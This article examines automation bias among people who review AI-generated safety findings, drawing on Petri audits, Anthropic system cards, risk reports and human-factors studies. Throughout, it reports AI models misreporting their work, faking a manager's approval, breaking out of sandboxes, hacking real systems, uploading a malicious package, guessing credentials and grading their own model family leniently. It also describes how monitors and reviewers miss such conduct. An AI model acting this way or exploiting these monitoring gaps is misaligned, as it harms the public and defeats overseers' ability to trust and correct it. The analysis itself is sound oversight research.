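# Automation bias among human reviewers of AI-generated safety findings

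## What is an AI-generated safety finding, and how can its human review fail?

Developers of large AI models and outside evaluators test each new system for dangerous abilities and behaviour before release. The tests produce more text than staff can read, so evaluators use other AI models to run many of the tests, grade the results and write up the findings. A person then checks and approves the write-up. That check may be unreliable. Research on pilots, doctors and other users of automated aids suggests that people who supervise a machine often accept its mistakes, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

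The human reviewer approves a safety finding, which is a statement about a model's dangerous abilities or behaviour that somebody uses to judge whether the model is safe enough. An example is "The model does not misreport its own work in long office and coding tasks."

### One finding from test to signature

Suppose a developer wants to know whether that statement is true of a new model. The example is invented, but its steps follow those of Petri, an open-source testing tool. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It has handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs.

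An audit begins with a seed instruction, a short plain-language description of the situation to test. An auditing agent, which is a model, then probes another model (the target) over many steps and reports what it found. According to *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' documentation for the tool, the auditing agent invents a user, drafts the target's standing instructions, simulates the tools that the target tries to use, and rolls the conversation back when the target resists. In this example, it gives the target the role of an assistant at a fictional firm, where a named manager must approve every change to the customer database. The target asks for approval in message 20 but gets no answer. It makes the change anyway in message 34, and in message 47 it tells the user that the manager agreed.

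Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, made Petri's simulated settings more lifelike and found that Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes reported actions it had not performed and skipped approval steps during long tasks.

Next, the transcript goes to an AI grader, a model that scores or labels another model's output against a rubric. Petri's grader comes with 38 dimensions, such as sycophancy or "concerning" behaviour, and gives each a score from 1 to 10 with a written justification that cites particular messages. In the example, it gives the transcript a 2 for concerning behaviour and cites message 20, where the target properly asked for approval. It overlooks message 47, so the score is wrong.

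A model then condenses all the scores into a summary, which states that the audit found no misreporting. The summary goes to the reviewer, the person who checks an AI-produced finding before anyone relies on it. The reviewer reads it, looks at a few scores and records an approval, called the sign-off. That statement can then go into the system card, the document that a developer publishes about a new model. Ahlqvist and colleagues note that the findings of automated audits now appear directly in system cards.

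The amount of material helps explain why the reviewer did not read everything. A full default run of Petri covers more than 170 scenarios of up to 30 turns each. That is over 5,000 turns if every conversation runs to its limit, and the grader assigns more than 6,400 scores.

AI graders do sometimes give wrong scores. In a joint exercise with Anthropic, OpenAI (2025) ran safety tests on two Claude models. One test used 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways, and an AI grader scored the answers. In one disguised question, a landlord who despised babies, old people and people with disabilities asked what to tell prospective tenants. The grader passed Claude Sonnet 4, which refused outright, but failed Claude Opus 4, which steered the landlord towards lawful criteria such as income and rental history. After reading a large selection of such cases, OpenAI's staff concluded that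 grader errors explained most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's own reasoning models. Human review changed this finding because people read the answers themselves.

A grader's set-up also affects how well it agrees with human labels. Ahlqvist and colleagues labelled 65 transcripts by hand and compared several graders with their labels. A grader that scored one dimension at a time agreed with the labels better than Petri's default, which scores all dimensions at once. However, all 65 transcripts had already been flagged for the behaviour in question, so we can learn little from the comparison about cases that a grader fails to flag.

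### Automation bias, complacency and deskilling

The reviewer in the example could have let the false sentence through in several ways, and they call for different remedies.

One failure is automation bias proper, the tendency to accept machine output and give too little weight to evidence against it. The reviewer reaches message 47 in the transcript and sees no approval anywhere above it, but keeps the score of 2, assuming that the grader knows better because it has read the whole conversation. Relying on a good grader is often sensible, and philosophers still debate when it becomes a fault. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) takes up this question.

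Complacency means checking a machine less than its error rate and the stakes call for. A complacent reviewer never opens the transcript, so they see no evidence against the score. Skipping a transcript would be reasonable, not complacent, if the grader erred once in ten thousand cases and the matter were trivial. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, as they do on most working days in an evaluation team before a release.

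Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided because a machine usually does it. After two years of approving summaries, the reviewer opens the transcript, reads every line and is willing to disagree, but can no longer follow a log of database commands well enough to see that the change went through in message 34. Checking which files the reviewer opened would reveal complacency, but not the other two failures.

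The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, defines automation bias as over-reliance on automated outputs combined with discounting of contradictory information, and concludes that it persists with new AI tools. Its main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI suggestions. Participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort, and when they viewed AI favourably. A safety reviewer may well face the same imbalance of effort, since agreeing with an AI grader can take one click, while overturning it means reading the transcript and writing down a reason. On deskilling, the report cites a clinical study in which doctors' detection of tumours without AI fell by about 6% within months after AI support was introduced.

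None of those people were safety evaluators. Bengio and colleagues also note that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how far people must answer for their decisions, and that long-term studies are scarce. Some researchers argue that weakened judgment could make people less able to oversee AI systems in critical sectors, but Bengio and colleagues consider this possibility highly speculative. The remedies they list include "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests its own staff for over-reliance.

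### Commission errors and omission errors

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, and a review procedure can guard against one but not the other. Skitka gives the standard definitions in *Automation*, a final report to NASA on five studies. A commission error happens when people follow an automated directive or warning without verifying it, or despite contrary indications. An omission error happens when people miss a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it.

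For safety findings, a commission error means accepting or acting on incorrect machine output. A clear example is a reviewer approving a grader's verdict of "not concerning" on a transcript that should have been flagged.

A reviewer can make an omission error without seeing a verdict. Anthropic describes how Petri's graders surface the most concerning transcripts for human review. Suppose they surface twelve transcripts, but not the one with the invented approval. The reviewer would still miss the misreporting, even after reading all twelve carefully. The same low score can thus lead to either error, depending on whether the reviewer is given it as a verdict to approve or never learns of the transcript.

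In a similar case, CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used an AI tool in 2025 to search its old test logs for cheating. The tool found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved hacking puzzles on three occasions, and its o3 model once, by looking up the answer online. The original automatic scoring had counted such runs as solved. CAISI's staff confirmed every case of successful cheating that they reported, which protects against false accusations. They warned that the tool may have missed other cases, which this check would not find.

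Skitka also measured both errors. In one of the five studies, 80 undergraduates steered simulated flights while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could err and that the gauges and map never did. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students without an aid missed an average of 3% of the six unannounced events (0.18), while students with one missed 41% (2.44). The aided students followed an average of about 65% of the six wrong instructions (3.92), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They did so even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time.

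These percentages should not be applied to transcript review, because a gauge in the red zone reset itself after ten seconds and the joystick demanded constant attention, whereas a reviewer can spend an hour on a transcript. The comparison on the silent events is still strong evidence, because both groups faced the same events and only the aid differed. Overall, the aided students did better, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided students. People with a machine can therefore outperform people without one and still do far worse on the cases the machine gets wrong.

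### Rejecting output that is right

A reviewer can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct machine output. When Anthropic placed models in fictional companies, some tried to report "wrongdoing" that was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. If an AI grader flagged such a transcript as concerning, a reviewer who had seen many false alarms might dismiss the flag because nobody was harmed. But the flag would be correct, because the model tried to disclose a company's internal affairs based on a misunderstanding.

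The catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong verdicts that the reviewer corrects. The false override rate is the share of the AI's right verdicts that the reviewer changes. Neither rate means much alone, because a reviewer who reversed every verdict would have a perfect catch rate but would also overturn every correct finding.

### Ability and threshold

Such rates combine how well a reviewer tells bad transcripts from good ones with how readily the reviewer calls a transcript bad. Signal detection theory separates the two.

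Take 100 transcripts, 20 of which contain misreporting. Reviewer A calls 16 of those 20 bad, and also 8 of the 80 good ones. Reviewer B calls 18 of the 20 bad, and 16 of the 80. B finds more of the misreporting but is no better at recognising it; B simply needs less evidence before raising the alarm. The theory puts numbers on this. Let H be the share of bad transcripts that a reviewer calls bad, F the share of good transcripts that the reviewer calls bad, and z the function that turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then:

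- ability (sensitivity, d′) = z(H) − z(F)
- threshold (criterion, c) = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A and B both have an ability of about 2.1. A's threshold is +0.22 and B's is −0.22, which means B is readier to say "bad". Reviewer C, who calls 16 of the 20 bad but also 24 of the 80, has an ability of only about 1.4. Asking C to be stricter or more lenient would not improve that ability.

AI graders have thresholds too. The system in CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) averages the confidence scores of several graders, each from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported the cases that averaged 5 or more. A cut-off of 3 would have caught more cheating and produced more false alarms, without changing the graders' ability to distinguish cheating from legitimate behavior. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that staff began with deliberately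 "overzealous" graders because people could weed out false alarms later but might never learn of cheating the graders had missed.

In these terms, deskilling lowers a reviewer's ability. Automation bias can shift the threshold without changing ability, so that the reviewer wants stronger evidence before calling a transcript bad once the grader has cleared it. A complacent reviewer who copies the grader's verdicts doesn't use their ability and calls none of the cleared transcripts bad, so H and F are both zero for those transcripts.

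### What a safety argument takes for granted

A safety argument is a reasoned case that a model is safe enough to train further, use or release. If it relies on human review of AI-produced findings, it depends on the assumption that the reviewer would have noticed if the AI had been wrong, which is a claim about the catch rate. High agreement between reviewer and grader does not support that claim, because a reviewer who accepts every finding without reading it also agrees every time. Good overall accuracy does not support it either, as Skitka's aided students showed.

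In the example, the developer's safety argument would rest on the sentence about misreporting and the reviewer's signature beneath it. The signature looks the same whether the reviewer weighed message 47 and let it pass, never opened the file, or read it without understanding the log. To rely on the signature as a second check, the developer would need evidence that this reviewer, given this transcript and a score of 2, would have refused to sign.

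## Where do people check AI-produced safety findings today?

In current safety assessments, people may check the AI's work when they choose test scenarios, read flagged transcripts, check scores, read the draft write-up or approve the conclusion. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes much of this work. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity.

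For the card's alignment assessment, which covers deception, recklessness and other unwanted behaviour, experts read hundreds of transcripts by hand. The tests generated tens of thousands of transcripts, and other models did extensive further review. Even if every hand-read transcript came from those tests, people read at most about one in twenty. They saw the rest only as a score, a flag or a line in a summary, if at all.

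### Choosing the scenarios

Anthropic's broadest test of behaviour, the automated behavioral audit, starts from about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most handwritten. As in Petri, an auditing agent plays out each scenario with the target and can rewind, so one session may contain dozens of conversations. For the September card, Claude Mythos 5 and a variant of it without the usual refusals ran about 4,100 sessions per target. Mythos 5 also graded each session on several dozen dimensions. If there were 36 dimensions, each target would receive nearly 150,000 scores.

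If none of the audit's scenarios brings out a behaviour, no later check of the audit can find it. Anthropic lists seven potential blind spots. Simulated situations differ from real use, and flaws in the simulated computers can reveal to the target that it is in a test. The audit also has little coverage of very long tasks, several AI agents working together, languages other than English, and subtle misbehaviour after a user has broken through the model's safeguards. The last blind spot is tasks that the target cannot complete without breaking out of its sandbox, the closed-off computer in which it works.

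Gaps of this kind have had consequences. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes, and 15 systems installed it. In its assessment, Anthropic concedes that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. It had never tested a hacking exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and that could not be solved within the permitted scope.

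A better grader would not have helped, because the audit contained no such scenario. Transcripts of the attacks did exist in the records of other tests that Anthropic regularly runs before release, but somebody had to find them.

### Finding the transcripts worth reading

Anthropic first relied on an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. The search turned up three incidents, which the company disclosed on July 30. But it missed a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access, which led to an omission error. Anthropic came across that set in August, while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in it, from January.

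The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for traces of internet access such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but nothing else as severe. Finding the known incidents again is some evidence that the search works. However, all four came from exercises built by the same outside partner, so it is weaker evidence that the search would catch other kinds of incidents.

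External testers sometimes catch problems that internal tests miss. While testing Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners gave the model a sandbox and a compiler that ran outside it. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to retrieve files it should not have been able to reach. The partner searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing. Anthropic rates the incident as low in severity because the model hid nothing and changed nothing outside the test. In the system card, Anthropic acknowledges that external evaluators, not its internal evaluations, caught this case and the hacking incidents. In a separate assessment, however, it says it identified the hacking incidents through its own search of old transcripts. Both accounts indicate that the pre-release audit missed the hacking incidents.

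Early in the training of Mythos 5.1, manual review found that some computer tasks rewarded destructive actions. In a few tasks, the model reached a login screen without a password and learned to guess common passwords or, in extreme cases, to create new access keys. Anthropic built a test for this behavior, and all its production models tried to guess credentials in every run. It then examined every computer-use task in the training mix and found that about half rewarded cheating or made it possible. The company had tested new tasks for loopholes before, but the older models it used were too weak to find some of them.

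The developer's threshold for flagging also affects what a person gets to read. Anthropic built one of its classifiers to flag only clear-cut cases of a model's final report contradicting what it did in a training episode. The classifier flagged 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's episodes in the tasks used to compare models. Someone who read only those episodes would find nearly every flag correct but would learn little about subtler lies. CAISI deliberately makes its graders flag too much, so someone reading their flags would see more false alarms.

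### How staff sorted 1,197 flagged chats

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that the company's filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging of suspicious traffic, so Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts.

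It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent in that period for harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful answers. Staff read all of the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either harmless or harmful ends.

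Staff therefore read 92 of the 1,197 flagged transcripts, or about 8%, and took the origin of the others as sufficient explanation. Sorting by origin saves a lot of work, but it assumes that red-teamers were only doing their job, and Anthropic's own report casts doubt on that. According to The Next Web, the company concedes in a footnote that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got hired at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's chats could have been among the 378. If exactly one of those chats was real misuse, a random sample of 30 would miss it about 92% of the time.

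Like CAISI's check of its cheating cases, this check could reveal false alarms but not missed cases, and The Next Web mentions no sample of unflagged chats. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Their length offers some support for that view because it does not depend on Sonnet 5's accuracy.

### Checking the scores

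A reviewer who reads the transcript may still miss a wrong verdict, because the text that misled the AI can mislead the reviewer too. Anthropic tested whether its new offline monitors, which examine a model's written reasoning for sabotage and reckless behaviour, would have caught the hacking incidents. They missed the PyPI upload. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic found that this had led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

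Anthropic's own first reading had gone wrong in a similar way. In July, it reported that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now thinks it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed, and explains that it was rushing to disclose the incidents.

Further experiments changed the initial assessment. Researchers edited the evidence shown to Mythos 5 and restarted it from various points in the transcript. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed the outputs from the incident, one at a time and without context, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. A reviewer who had only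 the transcript and the monitor's verdict would not have seen either result.

An AI grader may also favour transcripts from its own model family. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them. It is the first Anthropic model to do so since Claude Opus 4.7. This suggests that Mythos 5, which graded the September audit, did not have this bias, so the finding matters more for any later audit that Mythos 5.1 grades.

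A small, constant leniency toward Claude would in effect shift the grader's threshold. It would have little effect on comparisons between Claude models, the main use Anthropic recommends for its audit scores, but it would make Claude look better than it should against another company's models. A person checking one transcript at a time would struggle to notice, because each score would be only slightly too favourable.

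Some newer scores rely on evidence that is not in the transcript. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successors to the September models on November 9. Their system card includes a measure of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. An AI investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity, and an AI grader then scores from 1 to 10 whether the model treats the situation as a test and lets that affect a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

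A model can recognise a test without writing that it has, so anyone checking one of these scores needs readings of the model's internal state and the skill to interpret them. cheema also objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, a reviewer cannot tell how far to discount the good scores in the same audit.

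### Reading the write-up

Once staff have drafted the findings, Anthropic adds another AI check. For the September card, it gave Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the alignment assessment and access to many of the internal Slack channels where staff had discussed the work. The model could also direct helper models, called subagents. Anthropic asked it whether the draft misrepresented anything, left out important concerns or otherwise fell short. Staff also told it to avoid reading discussions of earlier reviews of this kind so it would not anchor on them.

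Mythos 5 judged the draft accurate and "unusually candid", and reported that the figures it had spot-checked matched the underlying data. Its reservations were about what Anthropic had chosen to include. Staff had internally grouped the compiler incident with two other observations, but the card covered those two only in aggregate. The draft did not mention a borderline audit result on sensitive content. The list of blind spots omitted some gaps staff knew about, such as thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours.

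Anthropic agreed with the broad conclusions and answered each reservation. It needed permission from third parties to describe the two other observations, and considered neither as concerning as the compiler incident. The borderline result was within the range of chance. No feasible number of sessions could characterise rare behaviours well, so the company regards this as an inherent limit of behavioural testing rather than a temporary one. The published list still has seven entries, and readers know about the omission only because Anthropic published the review.

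That last point is a strength of the procedure, since most outside readers have no internal record to compare with the public text. But the reviewer, Mythos 5, was not independent of the audit. Although it was a different model from those under assessment, as it noted, it had run many of the audit sessions and graded all of them. If it tends to mistake some kind of misbehaviour for harmless conduct, it could make that mistake when grading and then miss it when reviewing.

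Mythos 5 had reviewed the August risk report in the same way, in 24 minutes. According to The Next Web, it began by stating that it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models, and called the draft candid and largely faithful. It then criticised one section as more reassuring than the record supported, noted that a mechanism for keeping test material out of the training data had failed repeatedly, and objected that Anthropic had fully redacted an especially informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time, but it published the report with the problems largely unresolved.

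People outside Anthropic also reviewed its Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

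METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Examples withheld from the public version still led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR has a much broader agreement for the hacking incidents, which gives it access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information.

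### Approving the conclusion

AI-graded transcripts feed into Anthropic's overall risk rating, but the people who approved the August rating did more than endorse the evidence in front of them. Anthropic argues in part that, given the results of the alignment assessment, severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. But in August it raised the rating from very low to low. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because recent incidents had left it less certain. According to Mythos 5's review, senior staff had argued on both sides.

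People grade some findings themselves before they reach this stage. In biology exercises with Mythos 5.2, expert teams wrote reports using the model, and graders scored them. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Someone must still decide whether such a number crosses a danger threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) calls these decisions "a function of vibes" and asks what higher number would have crossed the line. He agrees with Anthropic's decision on biology but disputes another, on the automation of AI research. Checking individual scores carefully would not settle that kind of dispute.

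### What Anthropic does not disclose about the checking

Readers cannot calculate a catch rate from Anthropic's published figures. In its overview of the September alignment assessment, Anthropic describes the human effort as hundreds of transcripts and "many person-days of expert time". It does not state there how many people read the transcripts, how long they spent on each, or how often they overturned an AI grader's verdict. It also does not separate the transcripts they read because an AI had flagged them from those they drew at random.

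The published account of the contractor chats includes more counts, but it leaves out how many people read the 92 transcripts and whether they saw Sonnet 5's reasons first. We also can't treat the staff's conclusion as overturning Sonnet 5's verdicts, because Sonnet 5 was looking for harmful biological content while the staff were looking for misuse, and a red-teamer's chat can easily contain harmful content without any misuse.

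If "many person-days" meant 30 eight-hour days and people read 500 transcripts, they would have had at most 29 minutes for each. With 300 days, they would have had nearly five hours. The hacking incidents came from runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours, so a reader with half an hour could do little more than look up the passages that an AI had picked out.

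## Why do people accept wrong machine output?

A reviewer might let an error through for lack of time, but researchers have proposed several other reasons. The evidence for some of these is much better than for the rest.

### Attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both complacency and automation bias to how people direct their attention. People with several tasks mostly watch the ones that no machine is handling. They check the automated task only occasionally and miss what goes wrong between checks. On this account, people can accept a wrong verdict without overrating the machine, because they never compare the verdict with the evidence.

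The flight experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999 fits this account. Students with an automated aid missed far more of the unannounced events than those without one, and often followed its wrong instructions. They underestimated the aid's accuracy, so blind faith is a poor explanation. They also weren't busier, since the two groups steered about equally well and rated the work as equally hard. The aided students seem to have stopped watching gauges that the unaided students watched successfully.

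A student could also have seen that the gauge disagreed with a wrong instruction and sided with the aid anyway. Skitka tried to separate the two explanations with imagined emergencies. In one, 70 students pictured themselves flying a plane after a loud bang. The flight computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed engine 2 failing. Each student made 18 choices about which engine to shut down. The stated reliabilities of the computer and the gauges varied between choices and were sometimes equal. On a scale from −1 (always siding with the gauges) to +1 (always siding with the computer), the average was 0.01. Similar tests with an overheating car and a nuclear reactor gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04.

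As a group, students who saw both readings did not favour the computer. In the plane scenario they followed the more reliable source, and in the car and reactor scenarios they also leaned towards whichever source called for action. Skitka concludes that the students in the flight experiment had probably not looked at the gauges before acting. This evidence is indirect, because an imagined fire creates no time pressure and a safety reviewer rarely knows exactly how reliable each source is.

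Asking people afterwards whether they looked may not establish whether they did. In a 1998 flight simulation study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots explaining their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. A reviewer could likewise sincerely but wrongly remember seeing an approval in a transcript.

Competition between tasks cannot be the whole explanation. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a review of the research, found automation bias in people doing a single task, typically diagnosis, when the machine's answer was complicated to verify. Lyell and Coiera warn that few of the studies tested the bias statistically against a control condition. Still, reviewing a transcript is more like diagnosis than flying, because the reviewer may have only one file open but has to keep many messages in mind at once.

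### The cost of checking

People may also skip a check because it doesn't seem worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this by asking online participants which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an exit, and the researchers measured how often people accepted its wrong suggestions.

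Participants who saw only the AI's suggestion accepted more wrong exits when the maze grew from 10 by 10 squares to 25 by 25. In mazes of 50 by 50, drawing the AI's proposed route on the maze reduced acceptance of wrong exits, because a wrong route visibly ran through a wall. The drawn route made no clear difference on the smaller mazes, which people could solve more easily themselves. Describing the route in words ("left, up, right") did not help even in the large mazes. In a small follow-up, the route changed colour after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

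*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) reports an experiment in which participants made both omission and commission errors when the software's alerts were wrong. Neither harder tasks nor interruptions changed how often they did so. The result for interruptions is evidence against the attention account. The result for harder tasks is weaker evidence against the idea that the effort of checking matters, because a complicated prescription may be no harder to look up than a simple one.

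The reviewer's choice can be written as a formula. Checking is worthwhile when

p × c × L > k

where p is the AI's error rate, c is the chance that checking catches an error, L is the loss avoided by correcting it, and k is the cost of the check.

Suppose that a half-hour check of a transcript costs $50, that the reviewer would catch 80% of wrong verdicts, and that correcting one avoids a loss of $10,000. If the AI errs in 5% of cases, a check is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $10,000, or $400. If it errs in 0.5% of cases, the same check is worth $40, which is less than it costs. The check has become a worse use of time only because the AI is more accurate.

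The answer changes again when the loss falls on others. If a dangerous model is released, its users and the public may bear most of the harm, while the reviewer is the one who spends the half hour checking. The last column below assumes that the reviewer bears 5% of the loss, through rework or embarrassment, but spends all of the time needed to check.

| AI error rate | Value of one check to everyone | Value of one check to the reviewer |
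|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1,600 | $80 |
| 5% | $400 | $20 |
| 1% | $80 | $4 |
| 0.5% | $40 | $2 |

When everyone's losses are counted, a $50 check pays for itself once the error rate exceeds about 0.6%, but it pays for the reviewer only above 12.5%. Between those rates, a reviewer who follows their own interest will skip checks that are worth making overall.

The formula leaves out the risk that checking can lead a reviewer to overturn a correct verdict. If that happens to 2% of correct verdicts and costs $1,000 each time, it adds about $20 to the cost of a check and raises the break-even error rate to about 0.9%. The formula also leaves out a benefit of checking. It treats the AI's error rate as known, but someone has to check verdicts to find it out. A reviewer who stops checking sees no more errors and may conclude that the AI has stopped making them.

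Volume also matters. An AI that grades 1,000 transcripts with a 5% error rate produces 50 wrong verdicts. A successor with a 0.5% error rate that grades 10,000 transcripts also produces 50, and in this example none of its misgraded transcripts is worth $50 to check.

### Rare errors

A more accurate grader also leaves fewer errors for the reviewer to find. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images miss a target more often when it seldom appears. Suppose 50 of 1,000 transcripts contain misreporting, and a grader flags 45 of those and nothing else. A reviewer who reads the other 955 is looking for five bad transcripts, or about one in 190.

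*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) looked at the opposite situation, in which the target is common. It used 758 mammograms from past screening at a Swedish hospital, half of them from women who turned out to have breast cancer within two years. In the original screening, where cancer was much rarer, radiologists had recalled 61% of the women with cancer and 2% of the healthy women. Three radiologists read the set of 758 without being told what proportion had cancer, and they recalled 81% of the women with cancer and 33% of the healthy women.

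Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the study radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and unconsciously became readier to call a mammogram abnormal. A signal detection analysis only partly supports this. The threshold for calling a mammogram abnormal fell from +0.93 to −0.22, as their explanation predicts, but the ability to tell cancer from non-cancer also fell, from about 2.4 to 1.3, and prevalence alone should not cause that. The two sets of readings came from different radiologists, and those in the study had no biopsy history or reported symptoms. Two of the three study radiologists also co-wrote the paper. The comparison is therefore consistent with a prevalence effect but cannot measure its size.

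Six weeks later, the same three radiologists read the mammograms again with an AI whose cut-off suited ordinary screening. This time they recalled 75% of the women with cancer and 14% of the healthy women. Their ability rose to about 1.8, and their threshold moved back up to +0.20, towards the AI's own. They did better overall, but with the AI they missed 39 cancers they had caught without it, and caught only 16 they had missed without it.

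After seeing the AI's assessment, the radiologists changed 168 individual readings from abnormal to normal and only six from normal to abnormal. About a third of the 168 changes were wrong. One reason for the imbalance is that the radiologists had flagged far more mammograms than the AI had, which left many more abnormal readings to reverse. They deferred to the AI most often on subtle signs, such as a slight distortion of the tissue.

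*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a 2026 review article, cites a report by Heudel and colleagues that automation bias is especially strong when a condition is rare, when the case is ambiguous, and when clinicians are short of time. A safety reviewer going through cleared transcripts just before a release could face all three at once.

### Fluent explanations

AI graders give reasons for their scores, and a reviewer may accept a wrong score because the reasons read well. The maze experiments offer little support for this idea, since people who got the route in words accepted about as many wrong exits as people who got no explanation. But a list of turns is not very persuasive writing. Vasconcelos and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which explanations made people accept more of an AI's answers, right or wrong.

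Conversation with an AI can make people too confident. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work easier, even when they switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases. The AI's fluency may have caused this, but that is still conjecture because the AI also supplied facts and arguments. A direct test would compare how many people accept polished and clumsy versions of the same wrong explanation.

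An accurate explanation can also fail to reveal an error. In the mazes, a wrong route had to cross a wall, so drawing the full route exposed the mistake. But the grader in the Petri example justified its low score by citing message 20, where the target properly asked for approval. A reviewer who checked that citation would find it correct and have no reason to read on to message 47. If the grader had instead wrongly flagged the transcript, it would have had to cite a passage as evidence of misconduct, and the reviewer could have seen that the passage was harmless.

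AI models show a similar weakness when they check the output of other software. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had models from four vendors look for security flaws in code accompanied by notes from an analysis tool. Notes falsely stating that a necessary safeguard was present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. Notes falsely stating that a safeguard was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models looked for the safeguard and found it. Although the study tested models rather than people, it matters for human review because an AI grader might accept a false all-clear from a tool and pass it on to the reviewer as its own conclusion.

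### Shared responsibility

People may check less because they feel that the machine, or a colleague, has taken over part of the job. In the flight experiment, aided students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. But Skitka asked about responsibility only after the flights, so some students may have agreed as a way to explain errors they had already made.

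Pairs did no better than individuals in another of Skitka's experiments, in which 48 students flew alone and 48 pairs flew together, with both members of each pair responsible for watching the gauges. On average, the participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events, or about 31%. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time.

Something therefore cancelled the benefit of adding a second person. Each person may have relied on the other, or both may have relied on the aid. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, so they may have been looking elsewhere. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, so it is weak evidence that a second reviewer makes the first one careless.

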